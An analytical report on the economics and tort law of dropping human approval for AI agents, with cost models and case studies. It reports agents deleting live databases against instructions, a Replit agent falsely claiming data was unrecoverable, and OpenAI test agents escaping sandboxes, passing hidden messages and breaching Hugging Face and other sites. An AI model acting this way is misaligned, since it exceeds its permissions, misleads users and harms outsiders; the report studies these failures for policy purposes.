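Even that result overstates the value of human approval, because the extension assumes that errors a reviewer misses don't spread. If they spread like any others, a firm's first review would cost $2 and save it only about 54 cents. The firm would do better to drop human approval altogether, even though it bears the full cost of the harm. With these numbers, reviewers would have to catch more than half of harmful actions before any review paid for itself.

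With perfect reviewers and a retained share of 0.4, which contract caps and gaps in tort law might produce, the firm again reviews nothing. Compared with the social optimum (the policy with the lowest total cost, whoever pays), the firm saves 53 cents per action and everyone else loses $1.20. In this example, reviews stop once the retained share falls to 0.5.

The two middle rows of the table show why outsiders may struggle to judge a firm by how often it asks for approval. Both firms leave 62% of actions unreviewed. One has cut back because its reviewers miss nearly everything. The other would have someone else pay for part of the harm, so it has cut reviews that were worth their cost. Making the first firm pay more would not help much unless it also found better reviewers.

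Suppose a second AI system can review actions for 5 cents each, an invented price, and catches 89% of the harmful ones, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test. The firm should then have it review everything, at a total cost of about 16 cents per action, even if the firm's retained share fell to 6%. Adding a person at $2 per action would not be worth the money. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in that test, a person refused only 6 that auto mode let through, so the extra protection would be worth about half a cent per action. A person that inattentive would be worth $2 only for actions with an expected harm above about $350.

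A firm may have good reason to replace human approval even if it pays for every accident. The share of accident losses the firm bears matters most when it removes approval without replacing it, or when a particular action is dangerous enough to warrant human review.

### Why checking may get relatively more expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the pressure to skip human checks will grow. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but their argument applies to any economy in which agents do much of the work.

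In Catalini and colleagues' model, every task has two costs. The cost of having an agent do it falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of having a human expert verify the result is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for a mistake to show up and divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. Firms automate a task when the agent costs less than a human wage. They verify the result only if that costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay for safety. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up the model's "Runaway Risk Zone".

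In the model, agents become cheap enough for every task as computing power grows without limit. Verification does not get cheaper in the same way, because it depends on human time and experience. Experience may even decline, because people gain it partly by doing routine work that agents take over. That would leave fewer skilled people to check the agents later. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience settles at the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience depreciates.

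The results depend heavily on several assumptions. The model takes wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that people do less routine work as agents improve. It also assumes that an AI checker shares many blind spots with the agent it checks, so that using AI to verify AI makes agents drift further from what people intended while the figures seem to improve.

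For a firm considering whether to drop approval, the most important assumption in the core model is that firms deploy an agent whenever it costs less than a human worker, regardless of the harm it might do. The claim that unverified deployment is rational for the firm therefore needs the further argument that the firm may expect its retained share of the losses from a failure to be less than the cost of verification.

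Catalini and colleagues formalise that argument only in footnotes and promise a full treatment later. In one, a firm sets its verification budget to minimise the sum of that spending and its liability for unverified harm. The budget rises with the firm's liability and the number of agents it runs, and falls as the agents become better aligned with human intent. In another, verification is partly a public good, because one firm's checks also produce tools and safety knowledge that others can use. Firms then check too little whenever they bear less than the full social cost of failures.

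Cheaper agents alone don't produce this result. In the approval formula, the best share of unreviewed actions doesn't depend on the cost of running the agent, so a fall from $20 to 2 cents per action would leave that share unchanged. But cheaper agents mean far more actions, and a firm running a hundred times as many would need a hundred times as much review to keep the same share. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more code, and describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision by the reviewer. A firm short of reviewers has to hire more, find a cheaper way to check, or accept the extra loss.

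Early evidence on AI checkers is more encouraging than Catalini and colleagues' assumption suggests. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed far fewer dangerous actions than the company's human testers. But these were mostly actions that someone could recognise as dangerous at the time. Catalini and colleagues worry more about slow failures, such as a weakness hidden in code that passes all its tests, and the coding-agent studies provide little evidence about those.

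Their model also doesn't fit approval before an action very well, because whether the firm can undo an action matters as much as how soon it learns of a mistake. An engineer would notice a deleted database within minutes, so the deletion would count as easy to verify in the model, but by then it might be too late to recover the data.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, is less pessimistic about firms' incentives. The paper models agents that divert computing capacity from their owner's work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. This reduces the owner's output, so the owner has a reason to pay for verification even if nobody can sue. Left to themselves, firms in this model may even spend too much on checking. If they all check more at once, their agents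 do more useful work and the firms compete harder for the same workers, which pushes up wages and leaves each owner with a smaller gain than it expected.

Pinter's answer is more mixed when diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Extra verification then has benefits that no single firm takes into account, which may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare in that case. Pinter's results differ from those of Catalini and colleagues largely because Pinter's misbehaving agent first wastes its owner's money, whereas Catalini and colleagues emphasise damage that the deployer can leave to others.

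### When rivals drop approval

Suppose two firms sell the same service, both with a retained share of 0.4 and perfect reviewers. One reviews two-thirds of its agent's actions, as the social optimum requires, and pays $1.53 per action. The other reviews nothing and pays $1.00. If customers can't tell the difference, the careful firm has to charge more or accept a lower profit. If both firms had to pay for all the harm, the careful one would pay less per action, $1.83 against $2.50. Competition favors whichever policy lowers a firm's own costs, so the effect of competition on safety depends partly on who pays for accidents.

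A firm that drops human approval saves money on reviews immediately, while the accident that would make dropping it expensive may not happen for years. In the meantime, a rival that keeps human approval could lose a lot of business.

Competition can also make each review more expensive, because a firm that loses customers to a faster rival loses sales as well as its engineer's time. Suppose this adds $1 to the original $2 cost of a review. A firm that bears all the harm and has perfect reviewers would then leave two-thirds of actions unreviewed instead of one-third. Most of the extra dollar is not a cost to society, because the rival gains the sale. Making firms pay the full cost of accidents would not remove this pressure, since it comes from competition for customers.

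There seems to be no field study of firms that kept human approval while their rivals dropped it. Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests under auto mode is at best a rough guide to how far a firm that keeps approval might fall behind.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The paper analysed the choices of 338 people who played a two-person race for at least five rounds. In each round, a Safe choice moved the player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

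Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings came from exploratory work that Fernández Domingos and Han did after their preregistered predictions failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results suggest that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when they bear the risk themselves. But because every player had a rival, the experiment doesn't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone.

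Economic models of AI races mostly concern developers trying to build the most advanced systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. In Fudenberg and Koh's, two firms keep racing if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. A company that uses agents to run salon bookings isn't in that kind of race, because it can drop human approval after a competitor does without losing the whole market. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety, so researchers need to establish the effect in each setting.

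Surveys show that managers feel pressure to move fast, but they are poor evidence about human approval of agents' actions. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 leaders at large US technology companies, 85% of whom said their company put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology evolved. The alternative was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which few companies would choose for any product. The leaders also said that 52% of department-level AI projects lacked formal approval or oversight, but this figure covers approval of projects rather than of an agent's individual actions.

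Executives may have more to fear from adopting AI slowly than their companies do. CIO Dive cites a survey by the AI company Writer in which 61% of executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisation through the AI transition. An executive with that fear might drop human approval even if the company would be better off keeping it.

### What holds firms back

Many of an agent's mistakes hurt the firm that runs it. If a coding agent deletes the firm's own test results or takes down its website, the firm bears the loss even if no one sues, as in Pinter's model. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports on an IBM survey in which 17% of incidents were severe, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. Firms reported consequences including data exposure and cascading system failures. Losses like these give a firm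 a reason to be careful when its own systems are at risk, but not when only its customers' systems are.

Reputation has a similar effect to a higher retained share. Suppose a firm would pay for 40% of the harm through the courts and its contracts, and would lose business worth another 30% after an accident. It would act like the firm in the table with a retained share of 0.7, and review 38% of actions instead of none. Reputation has this effect only if customers hear about the accident and can connect it to the agent. A firm that sells a single product to a few large clients probably stands to lose more business than one whose customers never learn why their booking disappeared.

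Some buyers ask about safety before anything goes wrong. In a survey by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, 34% of businesses named security and governance as the top factor in choosing an agent platform, while only 2% named how soon the platform would pay off (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). But buyers may take the payoff for granted, and vendors of agent software have reason to publish reassuring surveys. These buyers are also mostly protecting themselves, and a salon's client has no similar chance to ask the software firm how it supervises its agents.

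Many companies report keeping people involved where the stakes are high. According to KPMG, 60% restrict agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half keep a person in the loop in high-risk workflows. Tech Observer reports that in a survey of chief executives by the software company Dataiku, 34% refused to let AI make business decisions without human approval, while 83% planned to put agents into full production during 2026. Both are possible because a chief executive can insist on approving major decisions while the company's agents edit files and answer customers unsupervised.

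Companies may also see automatic controls as a way to run more agents. ITPro reports that organisations that build controls into their AI systems run 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance. The controls may not have caused the difference, since larger and more technically capable companies probably build in more controls and run more agents. But the difference is consistent with reviewers' time limiting how many agents a company can supervise by hand. Deloitte (2026) found that 61% of leaders expect most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them.

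### Approval for the few actions that matter most

The formula treats all actions as equally dangerous, which makes the choice look harder than it often is. Suppose two of 100 actions are irreversible and have an expected harm of $40 each, while the other 98 have a combined expected harm of $20. The average is still $1 per action. Ignoring the spread of errors, reviewing all 100 would cost $200 and reviewing none would cost $100. A perfect reviewer who checked only the two irreversible actions would cost $4 and leave $20 of expected harm, for a total of $24.

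A firm may choose this policy even if it bears only part of the loss. Reviewing an action pays for itself when sqh is greater than c, where h is now the expected harm of that action. With perfect reviewers and a retained share of 0.4, the firm would review any action with an expected harm above $5. If its reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, the threshold would rise to about $37, and reviewing the two irreversible actions would still be worthwhile, though only barely. Reviewers who see two requests instead of a hundred might also examine each one more carefully.

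Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, support selective review, partly because of approval fatigue. They want a person to step in before an action if it is consequential and hard to reverse, if uncertainty is high, or if it affects someone other than the person who gave the instruction. A firm looking only at its own costs would tend to neglect cases of that last kind. Some actions may need human approval even when dropping it would be profitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts decisions with a legal effect on an individual in this category under the EU's data protection law, and concludes that a firm needs to set different levels of autonomy for different kinds of action.

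Selective review depends on recognising dangerous actions in advance. The salon software firm's agent mistook live data for test data, so a rule that relied on the agent's own description would have let the deletion through. Requiring approval for any deletion that used the live database's credentials would have held the command until the engineer approved it. Such a rule takes little effort to apply, but someone has to keep an up-to-date list of the credentials that give access to the live database.

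Outsiders can't easily tell which firms have dropped human approval. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They chose documents with unusually detailed descriptions, and 40 showed which tools the agent used, but only 6 clearly explained where it had to stop for a check. A company may also have controls that it doesn't publish. A salon owner who wanted to know whether a supplier's agent gets approval before deleting client records would probably have to ask the supplier.

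## Losses caused by agents acting without approval, and who bore them

Two founders have each publicly described how a coding agent deleted their company's live database. Both got their data back, and neither deletion seems to have led to a lawsuit or an insurance claim. The best-documented harm to outsiders came from developers' own tests, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of organisations not involved in the testing.

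### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a development platform. The app's database also ran on Replit, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and the agent could change live data. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

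Lemkin still nominally required human approval. The project was under a freeze on changes, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent was instructed to show every proposed change before making it. But both rules seem to have existed only as instructions, which the agent could ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started automatically separating test databases from live ones. NDTV reported that Replit was also developing a mode for planning work without putting the code at risk. Replit would have needed both changes less if its software had already enforced the freeze.

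After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the earlier version. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, so he lost time but no records. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Masad promised a refund but didn't name a sum.

PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies, lost its live database and backups in April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted both with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and left the business in chaos for 30 hours.

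Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane complained that Railway let one request wipe a storage volume without confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that an access token with broad permissions let an agent working on a test environment reach production. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to PocketOS's decision to give the agent access to production. Both explanations can be right, since either a narrower token or a confirmation step might have prevented the deletion. A person would have had to give the confirmation, though, because an agent that sent the request could presumably also have confirmed it.

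PocketOS first rebuilt what it could by hand. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion of Crane's post. The post drew 4.5 million views, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for help.

PocketOS and its customers bore the disruption, and Railway did some of the recovery work. Like the salons in the earlier example, the rental companies had no say over the agent's permissions, though Crane says some of them cannot operate without PocketOS. Nobody seems to have reported any payment to the rental companies.

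In both cases, the permanent loss depended on whether someone could restore the data. An approval prompt might have stopped either deletion, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A backup that the agent can't reach limits the damage even when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and most of them ran on an unreleased research model. They were supposed to run code in sandboxes with no internet access. They got out through the sandboxes' connection to an internal service that supplied software packages, and no person directed what they did next.

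OpenAI ran these tests without the automated review and other controls that it uses in its products, and without its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. People also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise that agents had been leaving each other messages on the package service, and testing resumed.

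Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that some agents had copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists.

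Hugging Face also had to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. The company instead ran an open model on its own machines. A small business without that hardware or expertise would have found the investigation much harder.

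When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems, and told Hugging Face. If OpenAI had not told it, Hugging Face might never have known whom to hold responsible.

### Who has paid for the breach

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published what the breach cost it. The closest available figure is for OpenAI's investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips) on it by early August. Three infrastructure experts valued that computing time at between $4 million and $15 million, and Forlini considered $7 million a safe estimate. OpenAI may have taken the time from its existing research budget instead of spending extra.

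OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It called the cost significant but gave no figure. The delays may well have cost it more than the investigation. These expenses give OpenAI a reason to prevent another breach, but they don't reimburse Hugging Face for its servers, specialists and staff time.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a public record of everything the agents had done. He wanted Hugging Face's users to build defences against future attacks with the computing power, so the $100 million is a poor measure of the loss. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request and that Delangue had not sued.

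The Next Web suggests that if the agents escaped on their own, the industry has a new problem that might justify a fund, but if an engineer set up the sandbox badly, OpenAI made an ordinary mistake and owes an apology. A court might instead hold OpenAI more responsible for a badly configured sandbox, because that is a more familiar kind of carelessness than failing to foresee a new kind of attack. OpenAI's account doesn't fully support either version. The company says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, but also that its own monitoring would have caught them.

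Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In an interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue blamed engineers' mistakes and compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people also leave to work without checking each step. The comparison helps explain why nobody approves every action, but these agents damaged someone else's property, whereas a leaking dishwasher usually damages its owner's. Delangue also argued that companies must remain accountable for attacks by their agents.

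The first reported lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, rather than from Hugging Face. LASST sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. LASST claims a loss of its own because responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources from other work. It also accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". California's attorney general sued in November after an investigation. The injunction LASST wants would not cover Hugging Face's costs, and neither company's account of the breach mentions an insurance claim.

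### Other outsiders

OpenAI's agents also reached other organisations, some before the July breach. They took over an application that Modal, a cloud computing company, was hosting for a customer, and used it to launch further attacks. By 28 July, OpenAI had found four affected services besides Hugging Face. These victims have said much less publicly than Hugging Face about what happened to them or what it cost.

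In May, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. The public learned of this only in September, from outside researchers and *OpenAI Agents Hijacked German Website in Previously Undisclosed AI Breakout* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The cost to the site's owner, if any, doesn't seem to be public.

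An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found in September that OpenAI's agents had also compromised two Hugging Face user accounts on 13 May. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for 2 Months Before Major Hack* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the agents used the accounts to probe the platform, though nobody found evidence that they got in. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the event in its August report. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had noticed the probing at the time.

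Some victims may never be able to show whose agent harmed them. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, apparently without success. According to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026), the lab saw similarities to OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to them. Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government four months after the first one. If they had succeeded, the government would have started any claim with months-old evidence and without being sure whom to sue.

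After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in its hacking tests. One model got into another organisation's production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its earlier review had missed (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*).

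Cathedral, a security startup, targeted Anthropic in October and said its AI agents had found ways into the company's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The case is about how well a company can defend itself against other people's agents, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a company stops approving its own agents' actions.

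### How far the tests resemble commercial use

The hacking tests are a poor guide to how often a company's coding or customer service agent will attack a third party's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that the models broke into real systems while trying to complete assigned hacking tasks. A company that uses an agent to run salon bookings has no reason to assign it such tasks. When OpenAI later repeated its test with the setup it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

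The legal relationships also differ from those in a commercial deployment, where the developer and its customer could each blame the other. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so no customer was involved. Hugging Face was not a party to the test and could not have protected itself through a contract about it.

However, one cause of the breach, agents getting stuck on a task, could occur in ordinary work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, or about 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that were stuck kept going and took greater risks. Companies also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as fixing a fault in a system the agent isn't allowed to change. An agent that then stops and asks for help is safer than one that keeps trying to get around the restriction.

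The breach also weakens the case for relying on a sandbox alone. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but it had to let software packages in. Many useful sandboxes need a similar connection, such as to a package library, a database or a customer's email. Experts told Axios that preventable weaknesses in the test environments caused the incidents, so building them better would help, but a company would still need to notice when an agent got out.

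After the incident, OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This may overstate how well the product works, because the reviewer in Codex checks only requests to leave the sandbox and so would not check an agent that got out without making a request.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim relies partly on hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already failed to follow up on what they saw in May. The company now expects on-call staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

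People could not realistically have approved every action the agents took. OpenAI had to search more than 7 billion log entries to find out what its agents had done, and although a log entry isn't the same as an action, no team could approve anything on that scale. Reviewing just the 17,000 actions recorded at Hugging Face would have cost $34,000 at the $2 per review used earlier, far less than OpenAI's investigation, but nobody could have picked out those actions in advance. It would have been easier to require a person's approval before restarting the tests after the incident on 5 July, provided that person knew about the warnings from May.

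### Missing counts and missing prices

People know about the Replit and PocketOS deletions because two founders with large audiences chose to post about them. A large company that suffers a similar accident can restore its backups and say nothing, and its customers may never learn why the service was down. Reported cases therefore miss many accidents, probably including most of the small ones. They also leave out all the times an agent worked without approval and nothing went wrong.

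The available counts don't solve this problem. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents. The first number is a minimum, the second may include harmless cases, and neither comes with the total number of runs. Even Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions counted only flagged sessions.

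A firm deciding whether to keep human approval needs to know the total number of actions agents took, including the harmless ones. Suppose 80 harmful actions cost $10,000 each. If they occurred among 8 million actions, the expected harm would be 10 cents per action, and a $2 review would cost more than it saved even if the reviewer caught every harmful action. If they occurred among 80,000 actions, the expected harm would be $10 per action, and a firm that paid for all the harm should review every action.

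The cost per incident is just as uncertain. The only published estimate from these cases is for OpenAI's computing time, and it varies almost fourfold depending on which chips the company used. Lemkin, Crane and PocketOS's customers don't seem to have put a figure on the lost time.

Delangue has called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by agents, including what the engineers asked for and each step the agents took. That would help victims identify whose agent harmed them. It would not cover accidents like the one at PocketOS, where an agent with valid credentials deleted its own user's data.

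## Negligence and responsibility for an agent's acts

Someone harmed by a company's AI agent who has no contract with the company will usually have to sue it in negligence. Suppose one of the records that the salon software firm's agent deleted noted a client's allergy to an ingredient in hair dye. Without the note, a stylist uses the dye, and the client spends two days in hospital. The client has no contract with the software firm and never agreed to its liability cap.

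No court seems to have decided a case like this. Solicitors Journal found none directly on the issue, though it notes that common law judges tend to focus on the people or companies that designed, deployed or benefited from software rather than on the software itself. The client could therefore sue the software firm, and perhaps the salon and the developer, but not the agent.

### What the client has to prove

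The client must prove that the firm owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the client suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is probably not the main obstacle for a client injured after a firm loses their allergy notes, because the firm can foresee that losing them might hurt someone. Duty would be much harder to establish for a client who only missed an appointment, because courts in the United States and England seldom let a stranger recover purely financial losses in negligence. The people harmed by the deletion of a booking system would therefore bear much of the loss themselves, however careless the firm was.

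On causation, the firm would point out that the stylist could have asked about allergies. That might reduce the firm's share of the damages, or defeat the claim if the court thought the stylist's mistake was serious enough.

Solicitors Journal also asks what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour the deployer can't really predict. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the client only needs to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Since the Replit and PocketOS deletions, a firm can hardly claim it didn't know a coding agent might wipe a live database, even if nobody could have predicted the exact command. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault between several companies.

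### The Hand formula

Breach is where the decision to drop human approval matters most. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant should take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L:

B < P × L

Judges usually tell American juries only to consider what a reasonable person would have done, but the formula shows what the lawyers would argue about. The numbers below are invented, except for the catch rates, which come from Anthropic's tester study.

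The first example is a reversible action, in which the agent changes the layout of a booking page. One change in 50 goes wrong, and fixing it costs $20, including the time of clients who have to book again. P × L is therefore 40 cents, less than the $2 per review used earlier, so the firm can let the agent make these changes without approval and not be negligent.

Now suppose the agent deletes records from a live database that has no backup. One deletion in 1,000 removes the wrong records and causes $100,000 of harm, including the client's injury. P × L is $100 per deletion, fifty times the cost of a review.

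However, a review is worth only the harm it prevents. If the engineer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, each review prevents $13.60 of expected harm, which still justifies the $2 cost. But if automated review already blocks 89% of the wrong deletions, only $11 of expected harm remains. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. At that rate, human review would prevent only about another 57 cents of harm, so the firm could reasonably do without it. An attentive engineer who caught half of what the automated reviewer missed would prevent $5.50 of harm, which would justify the $2.

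The client's lawyer could argue that the firm should have kept a backup the agent couldn't reach, or given the agent a credential that couldn't delete live records. A jury may accept either argument more readily than the argument that the firm should have required human approval. A backup would also weaken the case for approval. If it reduced the loss from a wrong deletion to $1,000, the expected loss (P × L) would be $1, and a $2 review would no longer be worthwhile.

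L includes everyone's losses, so a firm can't defend itself by arguing that most of the harm would have fallen on strangers. But a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. With automated review and no backup, an expected $11 of harm per deletion would remain, and the firm might bear none of the part that falls on strangers. Hawthorne raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

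One alternative is strict liability, which a Singapore government agency discussed in a May 2026 paper. Solicitors Journal describes a comparison with animals. The owner of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if the owner was at fault or knew the animal was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal may be liable regardless. An agent with wide permissions might be treated like a wild animal. Critics object that strict liability treats careful and careless firms alike, although a careful firm would have fewer accidents to pay for.

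### Custom, defaults and inattentive reviewers

Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand's court held the tugs' owner responsible for not having working radios on board, even though most tug companies didn't supply them.

Industry custom now favours the deployer for routine code changes, because several large developers offer automated review and much of the industry uses it. Custom helps the deployer less when the agent can delete live data. Singapore's IMDA recommends approval before irreversible acts, and Kunsman at Gusto switches to manual approval for production infrastructure. The client's lawyer could call someone like Kunsman as an expert witness.

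A small deployer, such as a salon software firm, has a respectable argument that it was reasonable to rely on the developer's default setting, because the developer has tested the product and the firm hasn't. The argument is strongest if the default changed without any action by the firm. But the developer chose the default for customers in general, and the firm knew that its agent had credentials for the live database. Anthropic also advises more care with high-stakes changes, so a deployer that relies on the default will have to explain why it ignored the advice that came with it.

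The firm in the example is in a worse position because it turned the prompts off itself. If it accepted responsibility in a dialog when it did so, that acceptance might help the developer in a dispute with the firm. The acceptance can't bind the injured client, who agreed to nothing, but the client could use it to show that the firm knew about the risk.

Evidence that people are poor reviewers can also help either side. A deployer can cite the tester study to argue that approval would have achieved little for the burden it imposed. But the study also weakens the position of a firm that kept approval prompts as its only safeguard, because a jury may ask why the firm relied on a check it knew was weak. The study is least helpful to a deployer that dropped approval and put nothing in its place, because another check worked much better in the study.

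### Would approval have prevented the harm?

Even if dropping approval was unreasonable, the client must normally prove that approval would more likely than not have prevented the deletion. An engineer who refuses only 13.6% of dangerous commands would probably have approved this one, so the firm could win despite having been careless.

The client's best reply is that the court should assume a careful review, because a firm can hardly excuse the lack of a review by predicting that it would have been careless. But nobody knows how often a careful engineer would have refused the command, and the answer may depend on whether the prompt clearly identified the live database.

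Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. If a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of some chance of recovery, a court may award that percentage of the total harm. Under this rule, a firm that skipped a review with a 13.6% chance of stopping a $100,000 loss would owe $13,600. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, the firm would expect to pay $13.60 per deletion for skipping approval, which equals the expected harm a review would have prevented. Under the usual all-or-nothing rule, it might expect to pay nothing. The proposal would give the firm a much better reason to keep a worthwhile but imperfect check. Courts would first have to extend the rule beyond medicine, and someone would have to estimate how often the firm's own reviewers catch mistakes.

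### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability would avoid much of this argument. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires human writers is liable for their inaccuracies, and if using AI removed that liability, the company would have another reason to replace the writers. Schneier also cites the Air Canada case, in which the airline claimed its chatbot was a separate legal entity but was still held responsible for it.

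Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about hiring and explain that, under the American rule, when several people are at fault, the employer takes on the employee's entire share. In a Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court made the employer responsible for the combined 64%.

Under this approach, it would hardly matter whether the salon software firm acted reasonably when it removed human approval. If a human engineer carelessly deletes a live database at work, the employer is liable even if a manager approved the command. Applying the same rule to AI agents would raise the firm's retained share without requiring the client to prove anything about approval.

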